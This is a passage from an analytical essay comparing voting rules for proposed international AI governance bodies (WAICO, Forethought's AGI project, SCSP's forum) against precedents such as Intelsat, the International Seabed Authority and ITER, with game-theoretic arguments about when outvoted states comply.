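Abstentions further lower the number of votes needed to pass a proposal if they do not count as votes. If 26 of the 38 members attended and 11 of them abstained, ten votes from the remaining 15 would be enough.

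Opponents can prevent a Council vote by staying away, but only if at least 13 of the 38 members are absent. If 12 are absent, the Council can still vote, and the proposal needs 18 votes instead of the 26 it would need at full attendance. In the 25-state body of the previous section, the same rule would let 12 non-holders outvote all five holders if the other eight non-holders were absent.

The table includes the first row because the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first member to ratify. Magliveras warns that in a body of three, two members could meet and one could decide. One member could decide only if the other abstained, since a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. In practice, China would need one partner's vote to pass anything, and its two partners could outvote it.

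### What China risks with one vote

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members: 16 in Asia (where it places Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. Of the six countries that produced a notable AI model in 2025, only China is on the list. Whether WAICO has 37 or 38 members, the 13 African members could block any proposal by voting together, while China could not block one alone.

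China can therefore lose votes in an organisation that it founded, but the Council's main tasks make this a modest risk. They include matching AI suppliers with buyers, training officials and engineers, encouraging open-source development and aligning technical standards, all for civilian purposes. Losing a vote on a training programme would do China less harm than the adoption of a standard that Chinese developers disliked. Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually produce binding rules.

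China will also have influence that does not depend on votes. Most members have limited AI capabilities of their own, as SESEC points out, and it is unclear whether they will shape the organisation's standards or mostly adopt Chinese ones. A government that wants cheap access to Chinese models may be reluctant to vote against China, even with 12 others on its side.

Financial contributions do not bring extra votes. The Council will set each member's dues according to that member's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and may consider the member's ability to pay. It can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, provided the money does not distort the organisation's aims.

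Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version of the same organisation, with binding safety standards and the means to monitor compliance. States would be equal in its plenary organs, which would give developing countries some leverage. Two specialised bodies, one for shared computing power and one for evaluating frontier models, would have "tailored voting rules" and remain accountable to the governing council.

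That allows a double majority in the bodies where technology matters most, but it would protect holders only if the council could not overrule them. For example, if the evaluation body needed a majority of holders to declare a model unsafe, but the council could make the same declaration by two-thirds of all members, the holders' majority would give them very little protection. The protocol creating each body would have to specify which of its decisions were final.

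### A project in which one state has 52 percent

Forethought, a research organisation, published a plan in January 2026 that would give the leading holder far more control. The plan, which borrows heavily from Intelsat, is for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

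The nine founding states would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chipmaking. Votes would be allocated according to equity in the project.

| Who receives the equity | Share | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
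| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Non-founding members, including companies | 23% | Only if a country holds it |

A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train very large models without permission and has not attacked members.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. By contrast, holder A in the 25-state body had 50 percent of the weight, so it needed one other member.

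How much the United States could decide this way depends on which decisions the plan treats as major. Its draft treaty lists the choice of company to build the AI, limits on the goals given to the AI, deployment, the release of model weights, the exclusion of members, enforcement and amendments to the treaty. The list omits starting or pausing a particular training run, approving a large run outside the project and changing the 10²⁷ threshold. Unless another rule covers them, the United States would decide these alone, although adopting the project's general safety policy would take a supermajority.

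The plan therefore lets one state decide whether a large run may go ahead, which is the most important decision in this comparison. Forethought's reasons are that the United States would otherwise be unlikely to join and that most decisions need to be quick. The need for speed is a fair argument for letting one state pause a run, but a weaker one for letting it start a run.

### Who could block a major decision

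For major decisions, the plan requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). This is a double majority, but the second count includes only founders.

If every share of equity carries votes, the United States has a veto because the others' 48 percent is well short of two-thirds. Any four of the other eight founders can also block a decision, because only five founders would be left. If the eight divide their 15 percent equally, those four have only 7.5 percent of the votes.

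The votes of states outside the founding group are not counted separately, and they fall just short of a blocking share. Even if these states bought all of the 23 percent on sale, received the entire 10 percent reserve and could vote with it, they would have 33 percent. The nine founders would have 67 percent, just above the two-thirds they need.

Non-founding states gain some influence when the founders disagree. Suppose the United States and five other founders support a proposal, enough to meet the required number of founders. If the eight founders other than the United States hold equal shares, the six supporters have about 61.4 percent of the votes and need another 5.3 points from non-founding states. A few large investors among those states can then bargain over their votes, but a state that cannot afford much equity gains very little influence.

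The 10 percent reserve would not change this. Half of it would be split equally among countries in good standing and half by population. With 193 such countries, each would get about 0.026 percent of the equity from the equal half. India, with nearly 18 percent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 percent in total. A seat on the project's board of governors requires more than 1 percent of the investment, and equity from the reserve is a benefit, not an investment. The plan offers non-members a share of the profits but lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership.

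### What happens when companies buy shares

If *x* percent of the equity carries no votes because companies hold it, the US share of the remaining votes is:

US share = 52 / (100 − *x*)

This reaches two-thirds when *x* is 22. Companies could buy up to 23 percent, so their purchases alone could give the United States two-thirds of the votes.

| Equity without votes | United States | Other eight founders | All other states |
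|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 15.0% | 33.0% |
| Companies hold 10% | 57.8% | 16.7% | 25.6% |
| Companies hold 23% | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Companies hold 23%, and the 10% reserve has no votes | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |

If the reserve carries no votes, the United States reaches two-thirds of the votes once companies have bought 12 percent. The plan would sell the 23 percent in stages, so if unsold equity also carries no votes, the United States would start with 67.5 percent, already above two-thirds, before any company invests. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the US vote at 52 percent of the total, whoever owned the rest, but it would then need a rule for who casts the votes attached to company shares.

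Once the United States has two-thirds of the votes, it needs only the support of at least five other founders to pass a major decision. The nine founders can form 512 coalitions, of which 93 meet this requirement. In Coleman's terms, the United States has a 100 percent power to prevent a major decision and a 22 percent power to initiate one. Each of the other founders has a 38 percent power to prevent and an 8 percent power to initiate. These percentages are based on independent voting, which would not hold among close allies, but they show how much of the allies' protection comes from the required number of founders.

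The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits that count and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. A United States with 67.5 percent of the votes could therefore release the model's weights, change the limits on its goals and amend the treaty without any other state's agreement. This may be an oversight, since the plan's main text clearly calls for "meaningful constraints" on US power in these decisions. The voting rule is also the most important sentence in the treaty for the other eight founders, and they should insist on changing it.

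The plan adds some physical protection. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for its data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would keep part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These measures could work even if the United States ignored a vote. Depending on how the switches operated, New Zealand might be able to stop the project despite having less than 2 percent of the votes.

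These arrangements protect allies of the United States, most of which already have money, chipmaking companies or close intelligence ties, but do little for non-holders. Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI. Members would replace the arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then, the project might already have built the system that the excluded states wanted a say in, and those states would have less to offer in return for votes.

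### Giving votes to companies

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) takes the opposite view of company votes. Its proposed Forum on AI Risk and Resilience, apparently an older plan from about 2023, would include the G20, developers above a computing threshold, and any non-G20 state that is home to such a developer.

SCSP calls the system "double-weighted". It would apply two weights within a single total, whereas the GEF's double weighted majority requires two majorities. States together would have twice as many votes as companies, and each state's votes would depend on how many qualifying companies it had, with a minimum of one.

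In an invented example, 20 states and 15 companies belong to the forum. Eight companies are American, four are Chinese, and the other three each come from a different state. The United States then has eight state votes, China has four, and the remaining 18 states have one each, for a total of 30. The companies share 15 votes, or one each in this example.

| | State votes | Company votes | Total | Share |
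|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 8 | 16 | 35.6% |
| China | 4 | 4 | 8 | 17.8% |
| Three other states with one company each | 3 | 3 | 6 | 13.3% |
| Fifteen states with no company | 15 | 0 | 15 | 33.3% |

SCSP wants governments to remain dominant over companies, but giving governments two-thirds of the votes does not ensure this, because they seldom all agree. In this example, the US government and the 15 companies have 23 of the 45 votes, a simple majority, so they could outvote the other 19 governments.

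Company votes also give the United States a veto it would not otherwise have. If only states voted and a proposal needed two-thirds, the other 19 states could pass it with their 22 of the 30 votes. When companies vote too, a proposal needs 30 of 45 votes, and everyone except the United States and its companies together hold 29. The American companies might not all vote with their government, but they would often share its interest on a proposal to restrict large training runs.

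A state's first qualifying company would not increase the state's own votes, since the state already has the minimum of one. A second company would raise them to two. This helps states that already have an AI industry, while a newcomer gains only the company's own vote. If the company's parent is American, the newcomer might well have less control over the company than it appears to from the vote count.

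The drawbacks of these weights are limited because the forum would agree on standards that national regulators could adopt, and would not be a treaty organisation. It would rely on peer review and market pressure against states that ignored the standards. SCSP also recognises that money could bring undue influence, so it proposes that governments provide most of the budget, each in proportion to its share of the votes.

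A Völkerrechtsblog post proposes a more cautious way to include companies. Developers, affected communities and representatives of member states would sit on an advisory council, where each group would have an equal voice.

### The call of September 2026

In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a call for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. Neither the United States nor China signed the call, and the body's voting rule had yet to be negotiated.

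The effect of the missing signatures depends on the voting rule. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the signatories have at most about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power. If votes were weighted by computing power, they could not pass anything that the United States and China both opposed. They could block decisions that required 85 percent of the vote, but only if their share was above 15 percent.

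If the United States and China joined the 21 signatory countries in a body with one vote per state, a two-thirds majority of the 23 members would be 16 votes. Sixteen of the original signatories could order a halt to training runs in both countries. If the 21 formed the body without them, they could adopt any rule they liked, but they would have no authority over companies in the United States and China.

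## Would both holders and non-holders accept such a rule?

A voting rule binds only states that join the body and stay in it. Each government compares what it expects from membership with what it could do alone, so a government with a good alternative to membership can demand more control. The United States could keep training frontier models outside any international body, while most non-holders have no frontier models to train.

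Blake and Payton draw on an argument by the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal that a state whose contribution is vital will not accept the same vote as everyone else, so the other members give it more control because they need it to join. According to Forethought, Posner and Sykes add that states accept being outvoted more easily if they have similar interests and care about the long run. A body of rich AI powers and poorer states that depend on them would lack at least the first condition.

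### When an outvoted state complies

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model a body that has no police or courts to enforce its decisions. Suppose a joint action works only if all members take part, and that it would leave each supporter better off by 5 and each opponent worse off by 10. The members as a whole gain if more than two-thirds are in favour. States that did not know which side they would be on would therefore choose a two-thirds rule.

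An outvoted member can save 10 by refusing to take part, but it then loses the benefits of future cooperation. It complies only if:

θ − B ≤ δU / (1 − δ)

θ is the harm the action does to an opponent and B is the action's value, so the left side is what the opponent gains by refusing. U is the opponent's average gain from each future decision, and δ is how much it values the next decision compared with the present one. If U is 1, δ must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91.

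When δ is too low, unanimity is the best rule that members will obey. Raising the threshold from two-thirds to 85 percent does not help, because a state that loses the vote still saves 10 by refusing. This is a serious problem for a double majority, which reliably protects a state only if that state can block a proposal alone. In the 25-state body, A and B would have that protection under a two-group majority only if no other member counted as a holder.

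Maggi and Morelli also find that members can sustain majority voting more easily if they usually agree, vote often or can compensate the losers. But if losers are compensated, a state may vote no just to get paid. If some decisions matter much more than others, the best arrangement can be unanimity for the important ones and majority voting for the rest.

Frontier AI looks unpromising on most of these counts. A government that believes one training run could give it a lasting lead has little reason to care about later votes, so its δ is low.

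The model assumes that members start out alike, but holders and non-holders do not. Maggi and Morelli suspect that powerful states would need vetoes when weaker ones did not, but they do not prove this. In *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting*, Macé and Treibich (2021) study unequal members and find that a body should give extra weight to those with the least incentive to cooperate. If the body cannot enforce its decisions, it may have to give some of them a veto. In a summary from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, AMSE (2019), states that would defy unwelcome decisions get a veto, those that might defy them get extra votes, and those that would comply anyway get neither.

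This is realistic, but it rewards governments for threatening to leave. Non-holders that depend on a body for access to AI would get the least protection because they would lose the most by leaving.

### What founders have chosen

Parts of this theory fit Blake and Payton's data on 266 organisations, which they used to estimate how an organisation's features change the probability that its founders choose a particular rule.

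| Feature of the organisation | Rule it favours | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Development bank or fund | Weighted voting | +76 points |
| Commodity organisation | Weighted voting | +30 points |
| A major power among the founders | Weighted voting | +8 points |
| International security | Unanimity | +48 points |
| Economic body other than a bank, fund or commodity organisation | Unanimity | +36 points |

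Organisations with more founders are also less likely to use unanimity. With other features held constant, an organisation with five founders has about a 50 percent chance of using it. With more than 40 founders, the chance is close to zero, and the chance of majority voting is over 90 percent.

A global frontier AI body would deal with security, have many members and depend on major powers, so these patterns suggest three different rules for it. The data also cover only the original rule for ordinary business in each organisation's highest body, so they can leave out a veto over a few vital decisions, which may be what a holder wants most.

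The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produce aluminium ore, shows the bargaining more directly. Australia was the only developed country among the founders, and it expected to be outvoted under majority rule. It asked that decisions be unanimous, and the others agreed so that it would join.

### Intelsat: a leader that shared some control

In 1964 the United States could have built a satellite communications system alone. Forethought writes that it instead gave up some control for the public-relations benefits of an international organisation, Intelsat. Under the interim agreement, members paid for the system by quota. A member needed a quota of at least 1.5 percent for its own seat on the governing committee, or could share one, according to the British government's treaty record, FCDO (1966).

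The United States began with 61 percent of the votes, Britain with 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany with 6.1 percent each. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days.

Under the original quotas, Australia, Canada and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, and the remaining members other than the United States, all European, had 30.5 percent. The United States therefore needed at least 4 points from Europe during the first 60 days, but none afterwards. If the European members all voted no, they could delay such a decision but could not stop it without help from Australia, Canada or Japan.

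The interim agreement left the permanent rules to later negotiations, in which US officials wanted to keep a board with weighted votes and, for the time being, the American company Comsat as manager. The permanent agreement of 1971 tied votes to use of the satellites but capped any one governor's vote at 40 percent. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their share of the votes. At the cap, the United States could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to block the second, so it no longer had an absolute veto.

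The INTELSAT agreement took effect in 1973, after two-thirds of the interim members had accepted it. Those members had to include states with a set share of the quotas (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). The members thus used a double majority to replace the original voting rule.

Intelsat is good evidence that a technology leader will share control if it starts with a veto, but weaker evidence that the United States would do the same with AI. A satellite telephone call needs a ground station at each end, so the system was of little use without foreign partners, whereas a company can train and sell an AI model without them.

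### The International Seabed Authority: a leader that stayed out

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. A 1994 agreement revised its rules and divided its 36-member Council into chambers for voting.

| Chamber | Members |
|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 |
| Major exporters of the minerals | 4 |
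| Developing states among the other Council members | Varies |

The other 24 members are six developing states that represent special interests, such as those of landlocked countries, and 18 states that the Authority elects partly to balance the regions.

Forethought describes the Council's rule as requiring two-thirds of the members and a majority of each chamber. The rule in the 1994 text is slightly easier to meet. If consensus fails, a proposal normally passes if two-thirds of those voting support it and no chamber has a majority against it. A 2–2 split in the four-member investor chamber therefore does not block a proposal, but three investors can defeat one that the other 33 Council members support.

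Mining plans have the opposite default. Once the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in each chamber, reject it. Two investors can then save a plan by voting for it. If an AI body copied this rule for training runs, the runs would be very hard to stop once its experts had recommended approval.

The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Voting was only part of the dispute, although Forethought attributes the US decision to the lack of weighted voting. In January 1982 President Ronald Reagan set six conditions for accepting the treaty's mining provisions. He wanted members' roles in decision-making to reflect their interests and financial contributions, and he wanted no amendment to take effect without each member's approval. His other conditions included assured access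 to the minerals and terms the US Senate was likely to accept, which meant no compulsory transfer of private technology.

The 1994 agreement met many of these objections. It guaranteed the United States a seat among the consumers if it joined, and with two allies in that group, it could block most decisions. President Bill Clinton signed the agreement that year, but the full Senate has never voted on the treaty, which needs a two-thirds majority. The voting rule helps explain why the United States refused the treaty in 1982, but does little to explain why it has stayed out since 1994.

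The United States also kept a 1980 law that lets it license seabed mining on its own, and in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing. A voting rule for AI could likewise satisfy American negotiators and still fail in the Senate, especially if US companies could continue without the treaty.

### Why non-holders might refuse

Non-holders also have reasons to stay out. If non-holders cannot block decisions, holders could attract them with cheap access to models and later raise the price or approve riskier training runs. Developing countries were similarly concerned about the World Bank's control of the GEF and obtained a different voting rule.

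Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans suggest that weak states accept this danger when they are free to leave. They find that, among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common in those that decide by majority or weighted votes than in those that decide unanimously. According to The Loop, such clauses do not make withdrawal more likely.

The right to leave would protect members of an AI body much less than it protects members of a lending body. A country can stop taking a lender's loans, but leaving an AI body would not shield it from a model that escaped its developer's control. Non-holders therefore have a particularly good reason to want a blocking vote.

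Non-holders may still accept less say than such a rule would give them. The Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 1 percent of the votes, and Britain with about 3 percent. Under Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, countries that stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted AI access, trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would be shut out of AI-related trade. A small government might well take that offer even without a meaningful vote.

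### What non-holders could withhold

Forethought argues that other countries could pressure the United States by withholding chips, chipmaking machines, workers or access to their markets. They could also supply China instead or start a rival project. Non-holders have other things to offer or refuse, but their bargaining power varies greatly.

| What they could withhold | Who would have most influence | Main weakness |
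|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Most of these suppliers rely on US military support |
| Markets | India, the EU, other large economies | Their own businesses would lose access to AI |
| Minerals | Large producers, such as Chile for copper | Holders can stockpile or find other suppliers |
| Data-centre sites | States with spare power and fast construction, such as the UAE | Developers can build elsewhere |
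| Recognition of the body's licences and safety standards | Any large group of states | Holders can still train models at home |

Minerals give non-holders less bargaining power than they seem to, because China, itself a holder, refines nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Data-centre sites matter more when holders are short of power at home, but the United States already has most of the world's computing capacity. Recognition by non-holders matters little if holders only want to restrain one another, but it matters more if they want every country to ban unlicensed training, because that requires laws and inspectors in places the holders do not control.

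Each non-holder also has a reason to make a separate deal. If 20 countries threaten to close their markets, the first to reopen can ask for cheaper models. Forethought therefore recommends that American allies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. The best time is probably before a holder has AI that can replace what its partners supply.

Competition between holders strengthens non-holders' position, because governments that can choose between two blocs can ask each for more. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) reports that leaders from Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended China's AI conference in Shanghai in July, as the United States was showing less interest in alliances. China's World AI Cooperation Organization already offers every member an equal vote.

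### Should Tuvalu count as much as India?

Giving each state one vote gives very unequal populations the same weight. If only the United States and China are holders, the other 191 UN members are non-holders. The 96 least populous are a majority of that group but have only about 4 percent of its population, while India has about 23 percent and one vote. Very small states may also be the cheapest to win over with aid or free access to models.

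In the Council of the EU, most legislation needs the support of 55 percent of member states, or 15 of 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal on population grounds takes at least four states, so three large countries cannot do it alone.

If the population test applied to the whole world, India and China together would have about 35 percent of the population, roughly enough to block a proposal that needs 65 percent. The United States has 4 percent and could not reach a blocking share even with the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada. The US government would almost certainly reject a rule that gave China so much more weight.

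Counting population only among non-holders avoids this. The rule could require approval from a majority of holders, a majority of non-holders, and non-holders with 65 percent of the non-holder population. India could not block a proposal alone, but India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil could together, since they have about 38 percent of that population. Small countries would still have an equal vote in the count of states, but a group of them could no longer approve a proposal for all non-holders.

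This third test answers the complaint about India but makes proposals harder to pass. Small states also have a claim to more representation than their share of population. Macé and Treibich find that a minimum representation for small groups can be justified when cooperation is voluntary, because those groups may otherwise have too little reason to take part.

### When a holder loses a vote on security

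The most damaging objection is that a holder outvoted on national security would ignore the result. Maggi and Morelli's condition supports this objection, and so do existing rules. The Council of the EU, for example, requires unanimity on security policy, although it decides other business by a population-based majority.

ITER, an international nuclear fusion project, makes a similar exception. The EU has about 45 percent of the votes, while the other members, including the United States and China, have about 10 percent each. But the budget, new members and amendments require unanimity. The United States and China have accepted small voting weights in a project where they can still block the most important decisions.

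One reply is to give holders a veto over the safety limits and let majorities decide inspections, testing methods and shared access. Each holder would agree to the limits before knowing whether its own developers would be the first to break them. If a holder were later ordered to halt a run, the order would enforce limits it had already accepted. It could still refuse, but refusing would be harder to justify.

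Defying the rule can also hurt the state that does it. If the United States resumed a forbidden training run, China could resume its own, and chip suppliers might stop deliveries. This would deter a government that fears its rival's models, but would do little to deter one that expects to win the race before the others can respond.

A vote may be useful even when nobody has to obey it. In *Abiding by the Vote*, Schneider and Slantchev (2012) study how states can communicate their preferences when neither their own votes nor the result binds them. If governments voted 24 to 1 against a training run, they would be warning the holder that many of them might support sanctions. But voting is much easier than imposing sanctions, so the holder could reasonably doubt the warning.

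Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting, in which each member has a budget of units and casting votes on an issue uses the square of the number cast. Ten votes on one issue would use 100 units, and a single vote would use 1. A holder could save its budget for decisions that affected its security, but it could still lose if its opponents did the same. Posner and Sykes accept that states may find the method too unusual to adopt soon.

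None of these replies would make a determined holder obey. They could persuade one that is unsure whether defiance is worth the cost.

### What the United States and China were willing to discuss in 2026

In September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States and China each saw the other as the problem. By November, the two countries were moving forward with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for reporting incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

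Neither step requires China or the United States to accept a vote by other countries, and neither country signed the September call for testing and oversight. China accepts equal votes in its Shanghai organisation, but that organisation cannot halt training runs. The United States has opposed even non-binding UN texts on AI.

An agreement between the two holders would in effect require unanimity, since each could refuse any limit. This fits Maggi and Morelli's prediction that states will use unanimity for high-stakes decisions when they cannot rely on future cooperation. The agreement would also leave every non-holder without a vote.

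Non-holders would gain influence if the two holders later needed help to enforce their limits, for example from states that make chips or host data centres. Maggi and Morelli find that an organisation can begin with unanimity and move to majority voting as it grows and membership becomes more valuable. But their model assumes members have equal power, so it gives little reason to expect that the two holders would ever give up their existing vetoes.
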